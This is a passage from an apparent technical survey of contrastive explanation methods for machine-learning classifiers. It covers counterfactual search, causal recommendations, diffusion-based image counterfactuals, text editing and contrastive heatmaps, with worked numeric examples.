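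In one test, simulated people changed only the top few features in the suggested direction until the decision flipped. On three datasets, the nearby references led to smaller changes more often than references drawn from all training cases or from all cases with the other outcome. However, the competing explanations used one set of directions for everybody, so part of the advantage may come from using directions chosen for each person and not from the Shapley values. The method also requires a set of past cases. In these experiments, the Shapley values came from an exact algorithm that needs access to the model's trees, so someone who can only query the model would have to estimate them by sampling.

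### When features cause one another

Switching features one at a time creates mixtures of two people, some of which may be impossible. A program can instead fill in the missing features with values that usually accompany those already switched, but this distorts the attribution. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that uses only whether an applicant is male. In their data, every good lifter is male. Filling in features by correlation gives sex and lifting ability an attribution of 0.05 each, although the model doesn't use lifting ability.

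The program can explain the model's decision without knowing how the features affect one another, because the model's output depends only on the values it receives, but the applicant needs to know this to act on the answer. Suppose every extra 10,000 in income lets her pay off 5,000 of debt. A raise of just over 5,000 then lowers her debt by about 2,500, and she has to find only another 2,500 to reach the nearest approved input. If her income didn't affect her debt, she would have to find 5,000.

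Dependence between features can also make a correct counterfactual useless as advice. If someone has the applicant's income and debt but 4 years in the job, tree C already votes to approve her, and tree B would too if her income rose above 3.5. But if she gets the higher income by changing employers, her years in the job fall to zero, tree C votes to reject her, and the model rejects her.

In their survey, Karimi and colleagues distinguish contrastive explanations, meaning counterfactual inputs, from *consequential recommendations*, which describe the actions that would produce such inputs. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still draws the same distinction. A recommendation minimises the cost of the actions and uses a causal model to compute how each action affects the other features. It also yields a contrastive explanation, the profile that results from the actions, but a contrastive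 explanation alone does not determine the actions. Most of the methods in the survey compute only explanations. Recommendations are harder to compute because data on past applicants alone can't establish which features affect which. If people with higher incomes have less debt, income may reduce debt, or a third factor may affect both.

LEWIS, a system that Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) describe in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, requires only part of a causal model. Someone has to supply a *causal diagram*, a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, but not the equations that say how strong each effect is. From the diagram and past inputs and outputs, LEWIS estimates two probabilities:

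- The *sufficiency score* is the probability that a rejected person would have been approved if a given feature had had a certain other value.
- The *necessity score* is the probability that an approved person would have been rejected if the feature had had a certain other value.

In an example with German credit data, Maeve was refused a loan. The loan's purpose has a sufficiency score of 28%, meaning that she would have had a 28% chance of approval if the purpose had been furniture. Irrfan was approved, and his credit history has a necessity score of 53%. The scores are probabilities even when the model is deterministic, because the diagram does not fix how much the other features would have changed. A feature can also get a high score through its effect on other features. For instance, employment could matter by raising income, even if the model does not use employment as an input.

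Galhotra and colleagues state conditions under which LEWIS can estimate these scores from data. When those conditions don't hold, it can sometimes only bound them. LEWIS also requires continuous features, such as income, to be divided into ranges, and it assumes two outcomes. The applicant's lender could count approve as the positive outcome and merge the other two, but the sufficiency score would then describe everyone who was not approved, including applicants the model referred.

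## Neural networks: searching for an input that yields the foil

One backward pass through a neural network computes the gradient of a score for all the features, and typically takes about twice as long as the forward pass that computes the score. This makes it possible to search for counterfactual inputs in networks far too large for the exact methods, but the search can't prove that no closer input exists.

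### The basic search

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* looks for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pulls the model's score f(x′) towards the desired score y′. The second keeps x′ close to the original input x, and the weight λ sets the trade-off between the two. For a named foil, f can be the logit of the fact minus the logit of the foil, and y′ can be a number slightly below zero.

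The small ReLU network from the section on exact solutions shows the effect of λ. It gives reject a score of max(0, d − 1), refer 0.3 and approve 2·max(0, i − 4) + 0.4, where d is debt and i is income. For an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2, reject scores 0.6 higher than approve. If the target y′ for this difference is 0 and distance is the sum of absolute changes, the objective for a debt cut of c is λ(0.6 − c)² + c. The best cut is then 0.6 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.1 for λ = 1 and 0.55 for λ = 10. No finite λ gives the full 0.6, and for λ below about 0.83 the best cut is zero. The program therefore raises λ in stages until the difference is close enough to the target. Setting y′ to −0.05 removes the remaining shortfall, because any λ above 10 then makes approve score higher than reject.

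Each step of the search takes one forward and one backward pass. With 500 steps for each of five values of λ and ten starting points, one explanation takes 25,000 passes of each kind. The search uses different starting points because a gradient search can get stuck. In the small network, income affects no score until it passes 4, so its gradient is zero at the applicant's income of 3. If she can't change her debt, a search that starts from her own file never changes her income, even though an income just over 4.3 would get her approved. A search that starts from an income of 5 would find this. The program keeps the best result from all the runs and can offer the others as alternatives.

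Features with only a few possible values need separate treatment. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* tested the search on a network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam and their race, coded as 0 or 1. The search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. Running it once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, then keeping the closer result, removed these values. But one counterfactual then had a grade-point average of 8.4, because plain Euclidean distance ignores how much each feature normally varies. Dividing by each feature's standard deviation lowered that grade-point average to 2.9.

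### Pertinent negatives and positives

Doctors often justify a diagnosis partly by what is absent. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever may have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen et al., 2018) applies this idea to neural networks with the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM). A *pertinent negative* is something absent from the input whose addition would change the output. A *pertinent positive* is a part of the input that alone is enough to produce the same output.

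To find a pertinent negative, the program looks for an addition δ to the input x₀. For a handwritten digit, this means extra ink. The program minimises

c·h(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

where c, β and γ are weights. The terms work as follows:

- **Hinge.** If sᵢ is the score of class i and P is the fact, then h(δ) = max{s_P(x₀ + δ) − max_{i≠P} sᵢ(x₀ + δ), −κ}. It falls as the fact loses its lead and stops falling once another class leads by κ.
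- **Sparsity.** ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and drives small ones to exactly zero, so that few pixels change. ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of their squares and discourages large changes to any one pixel.
- **Autoencoder.** AE is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. It reconstructs images poorly if they differ from its training data, so this term penalises unrealistic results.

At each step, the program moves δ against the gradient of all the terms except ‖δ‖₁. It then moves each component of δ towards zero by β, sets those already within β of zero to zero, and removes any change outside the permitted range. Dhurandhar and colleagues try nine values of c with 1,000 steps each, which takes 9,000 forward and backward passes per pertinent negative.

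For a pertinent positive, δ contains only parts of the original input, and everything else is blank. The hinge becomes max{max_{i≠P} sᵢ(δ) − s_P(δ), −κ}, and the autoencoder term applies to δ alone. The result resembles an AXp but gives a weaker guarantee, because the program checks it only with the remaining features blank, not for all their possible values. The method also requires choosing a value to represent "blank". Black is an obvious choice for the background of a digit, but an income of 0 does not mean that the income is unknown.

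The published hinge accepts any class other than the fact. In one experiment, a network sorted invoices into low, medium and high risk. For an invoice at medium risk, the program found that the nearest change led to high risk, namely the vendor's appearance on a list of forbidden parties. This doesn't help someone who wants to know why the risk was medium rather than low. To target a foil Q, the hinge should be

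h_Q(δ) = max{max_{i≠Q} sᵢ(x₀ + δ) − s_Q(x₀ + δ), −κ}

This stays positive until Q scores at least as high as every other class. Comparing Q only with the fact is not enough. At the projection in the lender's linear model, reject and approve tied at 0.89, but refer scored 1.02. With κ = 0, the published hinge and a hinge that compares only reject and approve are both zero at that point. The targeted hinge is 0.13, so the search continues towards approval.

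When the foil is named, additions alone may also not be enough to reach it. For example, adding ink can turn a 3 into an 8, but turning an 8 into a 3 requires removing ink. For such foils, the program has to allow removals too, and its answer becomes an ordinary counterfactual input. A targeted pertinent positive only has to keep the score of the fact P above that of the foil Q, so its hinge loss is max{s_Q(δ) − s_P(δ), −κ}.

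Dhurandhar and colleagues report that all their pertinent negatives changed the output, and that experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives for a sample of invoices. But the experts judged whether the pertinent negatives made sense, and one can make sense without reflecting what the network relied on most.

### Adversarial noise

In images, the smallest change that yields the foil is often invisible. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Suppose each number ranges from 0 to 1 and affects the score difference at a rate of 0.01. Now change every number by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that favours the foil. The score difference shifts by 196,608 × 0.004 × 0.01 ≈ 7.9, because many small effects add up. The loan applicant has only three features, so tiny changes to them can't add up in this way.

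Researchers call such a change an *adversarial perturbation*. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes it as essentially a counterfactual that fails as an explanation because the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real images. The new pixel values do make the network output the foil, but the asker sees two pictures that look identical and learns nothing about what separates the classes. A distance that favours changing fewer pixels doesn't solve the problem, since a few altered pixels can be just as meaningless.

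### Searching with an image generator

Many methods therefore limit the search to images that a *generative model* can produce. CEM's autoencoder limits it less strictly, because it only penalises unrealistic images. A stricter option is a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise from images and can turn pure noise into a realistic picture by removing a little at a time. To find a counterfactual, the program adds noise to the original photo, then follows the classifier's gradient towards the foil while the diffusion model removes the noise.

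The classifier learned from clean images, so the program needs a clean version of the noisy picture at every step. DiME (2022) ran a new denoising process each time, so the amount of computation grew with the square of the number of steps. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the clean image in one step and edits only the pixels with the largest gradients. It runs over 30 times faster than DiME.

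Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, keep the noise at one level throughout. To turn a neutral face into one that the classifier labels as smiling, their program works like this:

1. Mix 60% of the photo with 40% random noise.
2. Compute how strongly each pixel of the current clean image affects the foil's logit. Select the top 5% of pixels, keep the largest connected patch and widen it slightly.
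3. Compute a loss that falls as the foil becomes more probable and rises with unnecessary changes to the photo.
4. Move the noisy image against the gradient of this loss, but only inside the patches selected so far. After the first round, the steps shrink as the foil's probability approaches 0.85.
5. Have a generator predict a clean image from the noisy one in a single pass.
6. Blend the predicted content into the original photo inside the current patch.
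7. Stop if the classifier gives the foil a probability of at least 0.85. Otherwise return to step 2, for up to 15 rounds.

The threshold of 0.85 also ensures that the model doesn't predict a third class, because a class with a probability above one half is more probable than any other. Step 2 is less suited to a contrastive question with several classes, because it uses only the foil's logit, not the score difference.

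On photos of celebrities' faces, the model assigned the foil to all of FiRe's counterfactuals, a *flip rate* of 100%. Generating 1,000 of them in batches of five took 6.37 minutes, or about 0.38 seconds each. That time excludes the 20.4 hours that Zeng and colleagues spent training the generator on four graphics processors.

They measure realism with the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), where lower scores are better. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) explains that a standard image network extracts features from the original images and the counterfactuals, and the FID compares the means and covariances of the two sets of features. FiRe scored 0.69, MaskDiME 0.71 and DiME 3.17. Guo and colleagues caution that the FID can be biased when large parts of an image stay the same. FiRe scored 3.14 on a version that reduces this bias by comparing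 counterfactuals with photos other than their originals.

The tests of FiRe all involved only two outputs. Guo and colleagues provide some evidence on named foils, using pairs of similar animals from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. MaskDiME's flip rate was 99.7% for sorrel horses and zebras and 100% for two pairs of cats, while DiME's was zero for all three. MaskDiME's FIDs were between 32 and 38, far worse than for faces. A foil that looks nothing like the original image would presumably be harder still, and would require changes to most of the picture, which masks prevent. *CounterFlow* (2026) left MaskDiME out of its comparison for this reason.

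Flip rates also depend on the classifier. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) re-ran several methods for explaining molecule classifiers, changing only the classifier. One method's flip rate fell from 98.4% to 68.8%. Flip rates from two papers therefore can't be compared unless both papers explain the same model.

### What the generator adds

An explanation made with a generator depends on both the classifier and the generator, and the viewer can't see which of them is responsible for a given difference. Suppose a classifier detects smiles only by the corners of the mouth. A generator trained on real faces may also raise the cheeks and narrow the eyes, because smiling people look like that. The viewer would then wrongly conclude that the classifier looks at the eyes. Conversely, if the classifier relies on a camera artefact that the generator can't draw, the search has to reach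 the foil some other way, and the artefact never appears in the explanation.

To find unnecessary changes, the program can restore one altered region at a time, much as Growing Spheres resets features. If the network still outputs the foil with the original eyes restored, the change to the eyes does not belong in the explanation. However, this test can't reveal a change that the generator was unable to draw.

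Realistic images can also be adversarial. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier's scores can vary erratically even among realistic images, and that a search for the smallest change may exploit this. Their program trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients, but stops only when the original classifier changes its output. It also blocks changes it has already used, so that a second counterfactual shows a different reason. In one example, darkening the hair and adding a beard each changed the output from "blond" to "not blond". The beard result shows a developer that the classifier relies partly on beards to judge hair color. Bender and colleagues argue that revealing such a reliance matters more than producing a good-looking image.

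*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) measures the non-adversarial flip rate, in which a flip counts only if it also works on a second classifier trained separately to imitate the first. This excludes changes that exploit a peculiarity of one network. But someone who asks why *this* network chose the fact may need to know about its peculiarities, so a low rate doesn't mean the excluded counterfactuals are false.

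### Swapping regions with an image of the foil

A program can avoid using a generator by copying parts of a real image. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts with the image to be explained and a second image that the network already assigns to the foil. The network's early layers turn each image into a grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing part of the image. The program tries replacing each cell of the first grid with each cell of the second, running the remaining layers each time to get the foil's probability. It keeps the replacement that gives the highest probability and repeats the search until the foil is the most probable class.

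A 7 × 7 grid gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs to try for the first swap. On photos of 200 bird species, the program needed an average of 7.4 swaps and 1.85 seconds per image for a randomly chosen foil, and 5.3 swaps and 1.34 seconds for a similar species. Handwritten digits took 2.67 swaps on average. Picking the best swap each time doesn't guarantee the fewest swaps overall. The published stopping condition compares only the foil with the fact, so the program should also check the other 198 species before it stops.

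The answers depend on the foil. When Goyal and colleagues used a different image of the same foil species, the best first swap was in the same cell of the original bird 78% of the time. When they changed the foil species, it was in the same cell only 42% of the time.

But the swapped regions showed the same body part in only 20% of cases, and one swap replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) requires both regions to show the same part and draws on several images of the foil at once. Its explanations were 27% more consistent in meaning than a competing method's and took about a tenth of the time.

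A region swap changes numbers inside the network, and there may be no photo that would produce the new combination, so the result is not quite a counterfactual input. The user sees a picture of one bird with another bird's beak pasted on, but this picture only illustrates the swap, and the network might not assign it to the foil.

### Editing text

Words can't change by small amounts, so a gradient can show which words matter but not what to replace them with. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduces a method in which a language model, the *editor*, chooses the replacements.

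In the first stage, the program hides between 20% and 55% of the words in each training text, choosing those with the largest gradients for the text's label. The editor learns to fill the gaps when given the label and the remaining words. In the second stage, the program gives the editor the foil as the label. It uses a binary search to look for the smallest share of hidden words that yields the foil, testing four shares with 15 rewritten texts each. If none of these texts yields the foil, the program starts another round from the three most promising ones, which takes 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 rewritten texts and as many forward passes through the classifier. Editing a film review of about 230 words and punctuation marks took 15 seconds on average.

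| Task | Flip rate | Size of edit, relative to the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions about a text | 91.5% | 33.1% |

In all three tests, the foil was the second most likely label, so the figures may be worse for less likely foils. The main benefit of giving the editor the target label is shorter edits. Without labels in either stage, the flip rate on film reviews was still 99.4%, but the edits grew to 36.9% of the text.

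One edit changed the classifier's prediction for an enthusiastic review from positive to negative by replacing "7/10" with "4/10". Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in many short edits, which suggests that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating. Such an edit is a good explanation because a person would not make a review negative this way. When people edited the same reviews, MiCE also changed only about 30% of the words they changed.

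Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE doesn't guarantee that every part of an edit is necessary. Here too, the program could undo the changes one at a time, though the result might read less naturally.

Newer methods use large language models as editors. *iFlip* (2026) reports that a single rewrite by such a model often fails to change the classifier's label. It therefore has the model revise its text repeatedly, using the classifier's confidence, the most influential words and written feedback, and stops early when possible. It balanced changing the label with keeping the edit small better than three earlier methods did.

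A language model can also write counterfactuals for its own predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates these by how often they flip the prediction and how much of the original text they preserve, and cautions that "minimal" does not mean no smaller edit exists. To measure the size of a change, it divides the number of edits by the length of the longer text, whereas Ross and colleagues, in MiCE, divide by the length of the original. Replacing 10 words of a 100-word text with 20 new ones counts as a 20% change in MiCE but 18% in this study. Neither measure separates the words that changed the label from those the editor changed only to make the text read well.

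## Neural classifiers: attributing the difference between two scores

A program can attribute the score difference to the features of the original input instead of searching for a changed one. For an image, the result is usually a *heatmap*, which gives every pixel or region a number and displays it as a colour.

### Subtracting one heatmap from another

The most basic heatmap is the gradient of the fact's logit with respect to each pixel. *Gradient × input* multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, and in a linear model this gives the familiar products of weight and value. Both rules are *linear in the output*: the map for a sum of two scores is the sum of their maps, and doubling a score doubles its map. If A(s) is the map for a score s, then

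A(fact − foil) = A(fact) − A(foil)

The program can make an ordinary heatmap for each of the two classes and subtract the foil's from the fact's. It can also get the same result from a single backward pass. The pass normally starts with a 1 at the class to be explained and a 0 at every other class. Starting it with 1 at the fact and −1 at the foil gives the gradient of the score difference, so a contrastive map takes no more computation than an ordinary one.

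In the small ReLU network from the last section, the gradient of reject − approve at the applicant's values is 1 for debt and 0 for income, because income has no effect below 4. *Integrated gradients*, which is also linear in the output, averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies it by the change in that feature. If the reference is an approved applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 1, the method attributes 2 to income and 1 to debt. These add up to 3, the rise in the score difference from −2.4 to 0.6.

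*Grad-CAM*, a popular method for images, uses the last convolutional layer. This layer outputs a stack of coarse grids, called channels, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each channel's cells, sums the channels weighted by these averages, and sets negative cells in the result to zero. Every step before the last is linear in the score.

### Where the subtraction fails

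The equation above does not hold for Grad-CAM because its last step is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In the lender's linear model, debt contributes +2.0 to the applicant's score for reject and −1.6 to her score for approve, a difference of 3.6. Applying the ReLU before subtracting changes the −1.6 to 0, so the difference becomes 2.0 and no longer reflects that her debt counts against approval.

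Taking absolute values before subtracting can cause a larger error. Income has a weight of −0.5 for reject and +0.6 for approve, so the true difference is −1.1. Subtracting the absolute values gives −0.1, which makes income look almost irrelevant.

Norms cause the same problem in text. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and some methods report only the length of the word's gradient. If a word's gradient is (3, 4) for the fact and (4, 3) for the foil, both have length 5 and subtracting the lengths gives zero, but the gradient of the score difference is (−1, 1), with length about 1.4. In all three cases, the solution is to subtract the scores first and apply the nonlinear step afterwards. Even then, a final ReLU hides every region that favours the foil.

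Eriksson and colleagues therefore removed the ReLU from Grad-CAM and the absolute values from FullGrad, another gradient method. FullGrad's maps were then negative everywhere, so a value's sign no longer distinguished evidence for a class from evidence against it. They had to normalise the maps before reading them as contrasts.

### Relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the logit of one class and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides what it receives among the units that feed it, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed, so the scores in the final map of the input add up to the logit.

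In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that LRP gave nearly the same map whichever class it started from. In a photo of a zebra and an elephant, it highlighted both animals whether the class was "zebra" or "elephant". They attribute this to the ReLU and pooling units. The image determines which of these units let a signal through, so relevance from every class travels back along the same paths to the same pixels, and only the amounts differ.

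To fix this, they make a second map for "not zebra", subtract it from the first, and set negative pixels to zero. They represent "not zebra" either by spreading the zebra's logit evenly over all the other classes or by reversing the signs of the weights that lead to the zebra's logit. Both versions are untargeted. For a named foil, the program would start the second map at the foil alone.

The result also depends on how much relevance each map starts with. Gu and colleagues start both maps with the fact's logit, so the difference between the maps adds up to zero before clipping. This difference can show where the evidence is, but it does not divide up the score difference. Starting each map with its own class's logit fixes this.

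Another weakness of the even spread is that a close rival of the zebra counts no more than a golf ball, since with 1,000 classes each rival gets 1/999 of the penalty. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the right unit, and the map highlights the wrong input feature.

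To test their maps, Gu and colleagues covered a 9 × 9 patch around the strongest pixel and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. On AlexNet, an early image network, it fell by about 0.21 for the first version and 0.20 for the second, compared with 0.16 for plain LRP and 0.08 for a random patch. On the deeper VGG16 network, the gains over plain LRP were small (0.38 and 0.39 against 0.37), and an older, non-contrastive method produced a larger drop, 0.45. But the test measures only the fact's score, which would also fall if the covered patch supported fact and foil equally. Gu and colleagues concede that similar classes still get similar maps.

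### Explaining a probability instead of a score

As the first section mentioned, explaining the fact's softmax probability instead of its logit amounts to a contrast with all the rivals at once. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, prove it, and the argument for gradients is short. Write p_P for the probability of the fact and p_k for that of a rival k. Differentiating the softmax function gives

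- p_P(1 − p_P) as the rate at which p_P rises with the fact's own logit
- −p_P·p_k as the rate at which it changes with the logit of rival k

By the chain rule, the gradient of p_P with respect to the input is therefore

p_P(1 − p_P) × [gradient of the fact's logit − Σ α_k × gradient of rival k's logit]

with α_k = p_k / (1 − p_P), which is the same weight as in the first section. Wang and Wang extend the result to other rules that are linear in the output, including gradient × input and Grad-CAM without its ReLU.

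For the applicant's logits in the lender's linear model (1.3, 1.1 and 0.5), the weights are 0.65 on refer and 0.35 on approve. To explain why the model did not approve her, the program therefore needs either the score difference or the fact's share of the two probabilities, p_P / (p_P + p_Q). This share depends only on the difference between the two logits, so its gradient is proportional to the gradient of that difference.

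*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) treats the foil as if it were the correct answer. It computes the loss that training would use to push the network towards the foil, passes the gradient of this loss back to the last convolutional layer, and then continues as in Grad-CAM. With the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_Q, the backward pass starts with p_k at every class k except the foil, and with p_Q − 1 at the foil. The applicant's probabilities are 0.44 for reject, 0.36 for refer and 0.20 for approve, which is the foil, so the starting values are +0.44, +0.36 and −0.80.

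This contrasts the foil with *all* other classes, and the fact gets only part of the weight. It approaches the score difference when the network is nearly certain of the fact. The table compares the three methods on the applicant's model, omitting factors common to a whole column. A positive number means that more of the feature favours the first side of the contrast.

| | Probability of reject | Loss towards approve | Reject − approve |
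|---|---|---|---|
| What the method contrasts | reject with 0.65 refer + 0.35 approve | 0.55 reject + 0.45 refer with approve | reject with approve |
| Income | −0.84 | −0.78 | −1.1 |
| Debt | +1.09 | +1.48 | +1.8 |
| Years in the job | −0.15 | −0.65 | −0.6 |

Years in the job has a third as much weight as debt in the contrast she asked about, but only about a seventh as much in the explanation of the probability.

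Prabhushankar and colleagues also apply their method to a network that rates the quality of an image from 0 to 1, with the squared error as the loss. It rated a compressed photo of a lighthouse 0.58. The map for "why not 0.75?" highlighted the lighthouse, and the map for "why not 1?" also included the cliff and parts of the sky. For a network with one output f, though, the gradient of (f − Q)² is 2(f − Q) times the gradient of f, so changing the foil Q only rescales the map or reverses its sign. The two maps could differ because the network rates each patch of the photo separately, which gives each patch its own f. If so, the maps may mostly show which patches the network rated below the foil.

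### A reproduction of the weighted contrast

One of Wang and Wang's examples shows how a plain map can mislead. A network gave a photo of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.22 for that species and 0.73 for northern fulmar. Blurring the regions that the plain Grad-CAM map marked as evidence against "albatross" should have made "albatross" more probable, but its probability fell to 0.01. When they chose the regions with the weighted map instead, the probability rose to 0.84.

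Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the experiment on a larger scale in 2025. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on CUB-200, a set of photos of 200 bird species, and used only images where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. For each map, they kept the positive regions and blurred the rest. They then measured the class's share of the combined probability of the top two.

| Class explained | Before blurring | Plain map's positive regions kept | Weighted map's positive regions kept |
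|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely species | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most likely species | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

With the weighted map, keeping the right regions was enough to make the network rank the second species above the first. Keeping only the negative regions should lower a class's share. For the second species, doing so lowered the share to 0.199 with the weighted map but raised it to 0.402 with the plain map.

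These results confirm the original ones, but Eriksson and colleagues point out that the measure favours the method. The weighted map is the gradient of a probability, so we would expect it to do better than the gradient of a logit at changing probabilities. The same objection applies to another experiment they repeated, in which tiny changes to the pixels along the weighted map raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy, while changes along the plain map raised the logit. For a named foil, the blurring test also omits the most relevant comparison, a map of the difference between the two classes' logits. Each class's share of their combined probability depends only on that difference.

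### Multiplying maps

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, multiply maps instead of subtracting them. They argue that for two similar classes, both maps cover most of the object and are too blurred to reveal a small difference between them. For each region, SCOUT computes

(map of the fact) × (complement of the foil's map) × (map of the network's confidence)

The complement at each region is the highest value in the foil's map minus the map's value at that region. The third map shows which regions make the network confident in its prediction, and it is usually sharper than the other two.

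Suppose a bird's body has a value of 0.9 in the fact's map and 0.8 in the foil's, while its head has 0.6 and 0.1. If 0.8 is the highest value in the foil's map, the complements are 0 and 0.7, and the first two factors give 0 for the body and 0.42 for the head. Subtraction would give 0.1 and 0.5. The product removes the body, but its values no longer sum to the score difference, so they can only rank the regions. The maps also explain probabilities rather than logits, so each map also depends on the scores of other classes.

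To show the user what the foil looks like, SCOUT takes a photo of the foil class and computes a second map with the roles of fact and foil reversed. The user sees the two photos side by side with the matching regions highlighted, much as in the region swaps of Goyal and colleagues. SCOUT is faster because it needs only a few backward passes, while the region swaps need an exhaustive search. It processed 26.5 images per second on VGG16 and 78.5 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.02 and 1.1 for the search.

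Wang and Vasconcelos tested the maps on the same 200 bird species. They simulated beginners, who ask about a random foil, and advanced users, who ask about the species that a weaker network would have chosen. SCOUT's highlighted regions contained a body part that distinguishes the two species 84% of the time for beginners and 64% for advanced users, compared with 76% and 56% for the search. Its advantage over plain heatmaps was larger for advanced users, whose foils resemble the fact more closely. But people labeled the body parts, so a map would score badly if it correctly showed that the network tells two species apart by the background.

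In a second test, people learned to distinguish two similar warblers from ten pairs of photos. Beforehand, all of them had answered "don't know". Afterwards, they classified 95% of new photos correctly if they had seen SCOUT's regions, 77% if they had seen whole photos, and 60% if the highlighted regions were random. This shows that the regions help people tell the birds apart, but not how the network does it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* that contrastive maps made users more confident than standard maps did. This is even weaker evidence, because people can become more confident without understanding more.

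### Projecting the hidden representation

Pixels and words are not the only things that can explain a score difference. The last layer of most classifiers is linear: it takes a list of numbers h, the *hidden representation* of the input, and computes each logit as a weighted sum of them. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, subtract the foil's weights from the fact's to get a direction u = w_P − w_Q. They then project h onto u:

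projection of h = (u·h / u·u) u

The projection keeps the part of h that separates fact from foil and drops everything that adds equally to both.

In two dimensions, let w_P = (2, 1), w_Q = (1, 2) and h = (3, 1). The scores are 7 for the fact and 5 for the foil. The direction u is (1, −1), u·h is 2 and u·u is 2, so the projection of h onto u is (1, −1). This projection gives scores of 1 and −1, which still differ by 2. The removed part of h, (2, 2), adds 6 to both scores.

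To test whether a feature matters for the contrast, the program changes the input or the representation and measures how far the fact's share, p_P / (p_P + p_Q), falls. Suppose hiding one word of a text moves h to (2, 0) and hiding another moves it to (2, 1.5).

| | h | Fact's score | Foil's score | Fact's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | (3, 1) | 7 | 5 | 0.88 |
| First word hidden | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
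| Second word hidden | (2, 1.5) | 5.5 | 5 | 0.62 |

The first word has a larger effect on the fact's score, but only the second affects the choice between fact and foil. The share depends on h only through u·h, and the projection doesn't change u·h, so the result is the same whether or not the program projects first.

The same test works for abstract concepts. The program removes a concept from h by repeatedly finding a direction from which a linear classifier can detect it and projecting that direction away, until no such direction remains. Jacovi and colleagues did this for a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Networks trained on this task tend to answer "follows" when the two sentences share many words. Removing word overlap lowered the share of "follows" by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral", but by only 0.006 when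 it was "contradicts". An explanation of the answer "follows" alone would have listed word overlap as a reason without showing that it had almost no effect on the choice between "follows" and "contradicts".

The method removes only what a linear classifier can detect. If removing a concept changes nothing, the last layer did not use it, but Jacovi and colleagues note that an earlier layer may have used it.

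### When naming the foil changes the map

If people explain by contrast, contrastive maps should match their explanations better than plain maps do. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) tested this on text classifiers. They trained three language models (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5), each in three sizes, and used LRP, gradient × input and the length of the gradient to attribute either the fact's logit or the score difference to the words of the text.

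On film reviews with two possible labels, LRP selected nearly the same words for the plain and contrastive questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is probably because, with only one alternative, the plain map already reflects the evidence against that alternative. For example, if the foil's logit is the negative of the fact's, the score difference is twice the fact's logit, so its map has the same pattern.

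The next task had five classes: psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist and physician. In 100 short biographies, three people each marked the words that explained the person's occupation, or that explained why it was that occupation rather than another of the five. They marked an average of 8 words for the plain question and 4 for the contrastive one. In a surgeon's biography, "medical degree" was among the words marked only for the plain question, presumably because physicians have one too. Still, the answers to the two questions agreed with each other about as much as different people's answers to the same question did.

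The networks' contrastive maps did not match the human answers better than their plain maps did. Across all five occupations, the two kinds of map differed in agreement by at most 0.06, whichever question the people had answered. One reason may be that Eberle and colleagues cut each map down to as many words as the people had marked, so a contrastive map that concentrated on fewer words would not have scored higher for doing so. Agreement with people also does not show that a map is right about the network. Gendered words were often among the networks' most important words for nurses and surgeons, but nobody marked any.

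The two kinds of map were more similar for some networks than for others. On the biographies, the rank correlation between them was 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa and 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2, but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which writes its label as text. The maps were also more similar when the network was more certain. This may be partly because the foil's map is then small, so subtracting it changes little. Eriksson and colleagues found that gradients tend to be larger for classes with higher logits, and that those of a dominant class can be three or four times as large as the others.

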